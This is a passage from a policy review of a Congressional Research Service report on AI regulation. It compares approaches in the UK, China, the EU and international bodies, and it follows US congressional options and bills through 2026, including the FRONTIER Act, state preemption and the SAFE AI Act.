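The last of these means that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. The regulators include the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority. Under this approach, equality law covers a biased hiring program whether or not the program counts as AI.

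The principles have no legal force, and a regulator can act only where it already has the power. To fill gaps in these powers, the government planned central support, including a search for risks that no regulator covers and help with regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision. It also expected to require regulators, after a trial period, to "have due regard" to the principles. They would then have to consider the principles but could give other aims more weight.

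Harris reports that analysts expected more regulation after Labour won the July 2024 election, and that they pointed to the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation. In the speech, the government promised to seek suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list an AI bill. In its January 2025 action plan, the government supported "well-designed" regulation while stressing regulators' duty to promote economic growth.

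Harris describes a bill that would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and accredit auditors. A member of the House of Lords introduced it, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law two weeks after the date on R48555, required ministers to report on how AI developers use copyrighted works but set no safety rules for models.

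### China

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Since then it has regulated AI technologies one at a time. The Deep Synthesis Rule, in force since January 2023, governs software that generates or alters digital content, including deepfakes. The Generative AI Measures followed in August 2023. They apply to services open to the public, including those of foreign companies, and cover the content of outputs, personal data, data security and intellectual property.

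The labelling rules put part of this into practice by requiring AI-generated content to carry a label, either in the file's metadata, where software can read it, or in a form that people can easily see or hear. Harris dates the rules to March 2024, which appears to be a year too early, since Harris cites a law firm's note headed "China Released New Measures" from 24 March 2025. The rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's marking duty.

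Analysts differ on what these rules achieve. Some think they restrict Chinese developers. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that they offer the public little protection and are a signal to industry that the state wants growth. In testimony to a US commission, Ngor Luong linked the rules to the government's interest in controlling online news and enforcing censorship. These views are compatible, because a government can police political content strictly and still do little for a user whose data a company has misused.

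Harris writes in the summary that China is working on broader AI regulation, but the report gives little evidence of this. A group of experts published a draft AI law in March 2024, but the National People's Congress had not taken up any draft. Its standing committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. The article promises state support for research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical standards and closer monitoring of risks, but does not set detailed duties for companies. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, continuing the practice of writing separate rules for each technology.

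### Is China vertical and the EU horizontal?

Harris cites an analysis by Błażej Sajduk and Dominika Dziwisz that calls China's approach vertical, with separate rules for particular technologies, and the EU's horizontal, with one set of rules across all sectors. The Omnibus also describes the AI Act's rules as "horizontal".

The EU's AI Act covers credit scoring, along with hiring, policing and border control. None of the three Chinese instruments that Harris describes would cover it, because credit scoring does not generate content. A Chinese borrower would have to rely on another law, such as the data protection law, which has a provision on automated decisions.

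In China, a public chatbot falls under the Generative AI Measures, whether people use it for homework or medical advice. In the EU, the model behind it falls under the rules for general-purpose models, which also apply because of the technology rather than a particular use. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is highly technology-specific. The bans on systems that make intimate images without consent also resemble China's targeted rules more than a general framework.

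The EU has also moved toward sectoral rules since R48555 appeared. The Omnibus takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and has the Commission write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. The preamble calls this "a sectoral approach". For other regulated products, the Commission can lift individual duties where sectoral law protects people equally well. The terms "horizontal" and "vertical" therefore fit how the two governments began better than they fit the rules a chatbot company has to follow.

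### The OECD, the G7 and the United Nations

Most of the international work that Harris describes is voluntary. The OECD's 2019 principles call for transparency, safety, accountability and human-centered values. By May 2025 they had 47 adherents, including the United States and the EU. In October 2023 the G7 built on these principles through its Hiroshima process, which produced 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Harris also covers cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes, which agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together for the most advanced models.

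Harris's discussion of international activities omits the only binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed in September 2024. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. They must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but they have much freedom in how they apply these obligations to private companies.

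Harris records that in September 2024 the United Nations promised to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against the appointments. The panel assesses research on AI's risks and opportunities but cannot make rules. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the EU was hoping for a global deal on AI now that the American midterm elections were over.

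## The options for Congress and what Congress has done with them

The Congressional Research Service report ends with six pages of options for Congress under four headings: using existing powers, creating new rules or authorities, supporting American AI development, and working with other countries. Congress could also do nothing. The report does not rank the options or estimate their costs.

### Existing powers

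Many laws forbid an outcome regardless of the tool that produced it, so agencies can enforce them against companies that use AI. Harris's example is the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In December 2023, the FTC took action against the company under its power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC alleged that false matches had led staff to follow, search and accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

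The FTC acted against Rite Aid without a new statute or a definition of AI, but it did so more than three years after the company had switched the system off, and the settlement binds only that company. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, although the law had not changed.

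No one fully knows the limits of federal agencies' existing authorities over AI. In November 2020, OMB told agencies to list those authorities, but Harris found that few had published comprehensive answers. Congress could ask the agencies again or have the Government Accountability Office compile the list.

Congress could also tell agencies to divide responsibility for AI among themselves, as they did for biotechnology in 1986. Under that framework, the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration apply their existing laws to genetically engineered products. All three may regulate a crop that makes its own insecticide, because it is a plant, a pesticide and a food. This approach suits AI in medical devices or lending, which already have regulators, better than it suits general-purpose models, which do not.

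The argument for relying on existing powers is that it adds no new burden on developers, but Harris presents the counterargument that states will fill the gap with their own laws.

### New rules and licensing

The second heading covers impact assessments, which make a company examine the likely effects of its system; audits, in which an outsider checks the company's work; and labels that tell the public when content is AI-generated. Harris's example of a labelling bill is the COPIED Act of 2025, which would require information about the origin of AI-generated or altered content.

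Supporters of mandatory audits say audits would create accountability without discouraging innovation. For that to work, the auditors must be independent, which is difficult if the companies they examine also choose and pay them. Business groups have not opposed all regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for example, wrote in 2023 that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy.

Licensing is the most demanding option in R48555 because a company must satisfy the government before it starts, whereas an audit usually finds faults in something the company is already doing. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence.

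Critics replied that licensing would protect companies like OpenAI from competition. A large developer can pay for lawyers and safety tests more easily than a startup can, and an open-source developer cannot control what people do with a model after releasing it. A high threshold would spare most startups, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders. Licensing also lost political support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's advocacy of licensing in 2023 with the federal government's later worry about overregulation.

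### Support for development and international alignment

The third group of options would help developers instead of restricting them. NIST could adapt its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for small businesses or particular sectors. Congress could also make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot program, which began in January 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing and data they could not afford alone.

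Congress could also authorize regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes its rules so that companies can test a product. Harris mentions the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's use of sandboxes and gives no argument against them, though one is that customers lose some legal protection during the test. A sandbox is most useful when a rule blocks a product for reasons that do not apply to it, and riskiest when the rule is meant to protect customers from that product. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total, though a waiver that long looks more like an exemption than a test.

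The fourth option is to align American rules with those of other countries, which could let companies sell the same product in several markets and regulators share their findings. Harris weighs these benefits against the fear of losing ground to competitors, but also cites warnings of a "race to the bottom" in which developers neglect safety to move faster. Congress has done more with the other options, and the main dispute since June 2025 has been over the states' role in regulating AI.

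### The moratorium and preemption

Companies complain that they must check and follow a different AI law in each state. Harris adds that the cost may fall hardest on startups. The complaint is strongest when laws conflict or cover ordinary business uses of AI, and weaker for the frontier laws in California and New York. A developer large enough to be subject to both can afford lawyers, and it can meet both reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within New York's 72 hours, since California allows 15 days.

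Congress can end such differences through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Harris reports the complaint but does not list preemption among the options or mention that the House had voted for it on 22 May 2025, two weeks before the date on R48555. The budget bill the House passed that day would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Forty state attorneys general had written to oppose the idea, objecting that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

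In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill failed later that year.

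President Trump then tried to pressure the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so states could still enforce theirs unless a court stopped them. But pressure can also stop a bill from becoming law. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill failed after a letter from the Administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

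The December order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026 as its National Policy Framework. The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that burden AI development but leave states their general powers, including those that protect children. It favored regulatory sandboxes and the use of existing regulators, and opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Apart from preemption, most of the framework's proposals are in Harris's first and third groups of options.

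The next proposal offered federal rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law, much as a 2024 bill discussed in R48555 would have done for the center's predecessor. The draft also included safety rules for frontier models and a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

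The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, by contrast, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

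### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of the draft into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its duties increase with the developer's size.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
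|---|---|---|
| Frontier | no minimum | publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

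The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The government would license the verifiers, not the models. To register, a company only has to file a statement and pay a fee, so registration is not a licence either. The bill therefore combines the audits and transparency rules in R48555 with a milder form of Altman's idea. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this arrangement can adapt as the technology changes because the bill does not write technical standards into law.

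The size limits partly address the objection that regulation protects incumbents. But a company counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a powerful model for its own use and sold almost nothing would need no framework, auditor or verifier. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

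The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. Suppose a model had $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $1 trillion. Its expected harm would be 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the precautions could be acceptable even if the people in danger received none of the benefits.

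Verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry, and the government could revoke their licences. But each developer would choose its own verifier. The bill would also remove one reason for verifiers to be strict by protecting them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless willful misconduct led to death or serious injury.

The bill's emergency orders go furthest beyond R48555. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

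These orders would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on that ground. Had the bill been law, Commerce would have had to follow its procedure to cite that ground in its June letter to Anthropic, though it might have cited another. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Administration regularly holds back models on unspecified criteria, which is an argument for such a procedure. But a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension as short as Anthropic's 18 days could therefore end before a judge examined the evidence.

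The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption has no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could sue to help enforce the federal duties, but a federal lawsuit would put theirs on hold.

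The preemption clause has no delayed start, but companies would have a year to publish their frameworks and longer to hire verifiers. State duties could disappear before the federal ones begin, although a state might argue that the word "new" spares its existing law. One endorsement in a Trahan press release carried by Capitol Releases asks Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblowers matter because much of the bill relies on developers' disclosures about themselves.

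*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, new language on containing models. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

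Senate negotiators have considered giving the government a power closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September, citing Reuters, that Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. They would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published the draft, which would override state AI laws.

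They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. One reason for a government role, given in OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, is that federal agencies have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can match. A private verifier would probably be weakest at the tests that depend most on this knowledge, such as judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

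A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make the most advanced developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text of the bill, S. 2938, also requires a plan recommending certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Of these bills, it comes closest to what Altman proposed in 2023.

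The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite position on the states. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's summary. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules. They would keep their protections, but companies would still face the differences between state laws that they complain about. The outline also calls for safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties, which all fit Harris's second group. Like the FRONTIER Act, it goes beyond that group by including emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

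### What Congress has enacted and what changes in January

None of these frontier bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Congress did put AI provisions into the defense authorization for 2026, including one for a Pentagon committee to study the most advanced forms of AI. Nearly half of the enacted bills that Harris counted were defense or spending bills with AI provisions.

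Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. Preemption will probably become harder to pass without strong federal rules in return.

AI has also become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both men to propose a select committee on AI and ask them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems by themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). No option in R48555 would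 prohibit a whole line of AI research. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*) care more about procedure and want Schumer not to repeat the private meetings he held on AI in 2023.

Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes, so a new AI law will still need Republican support.
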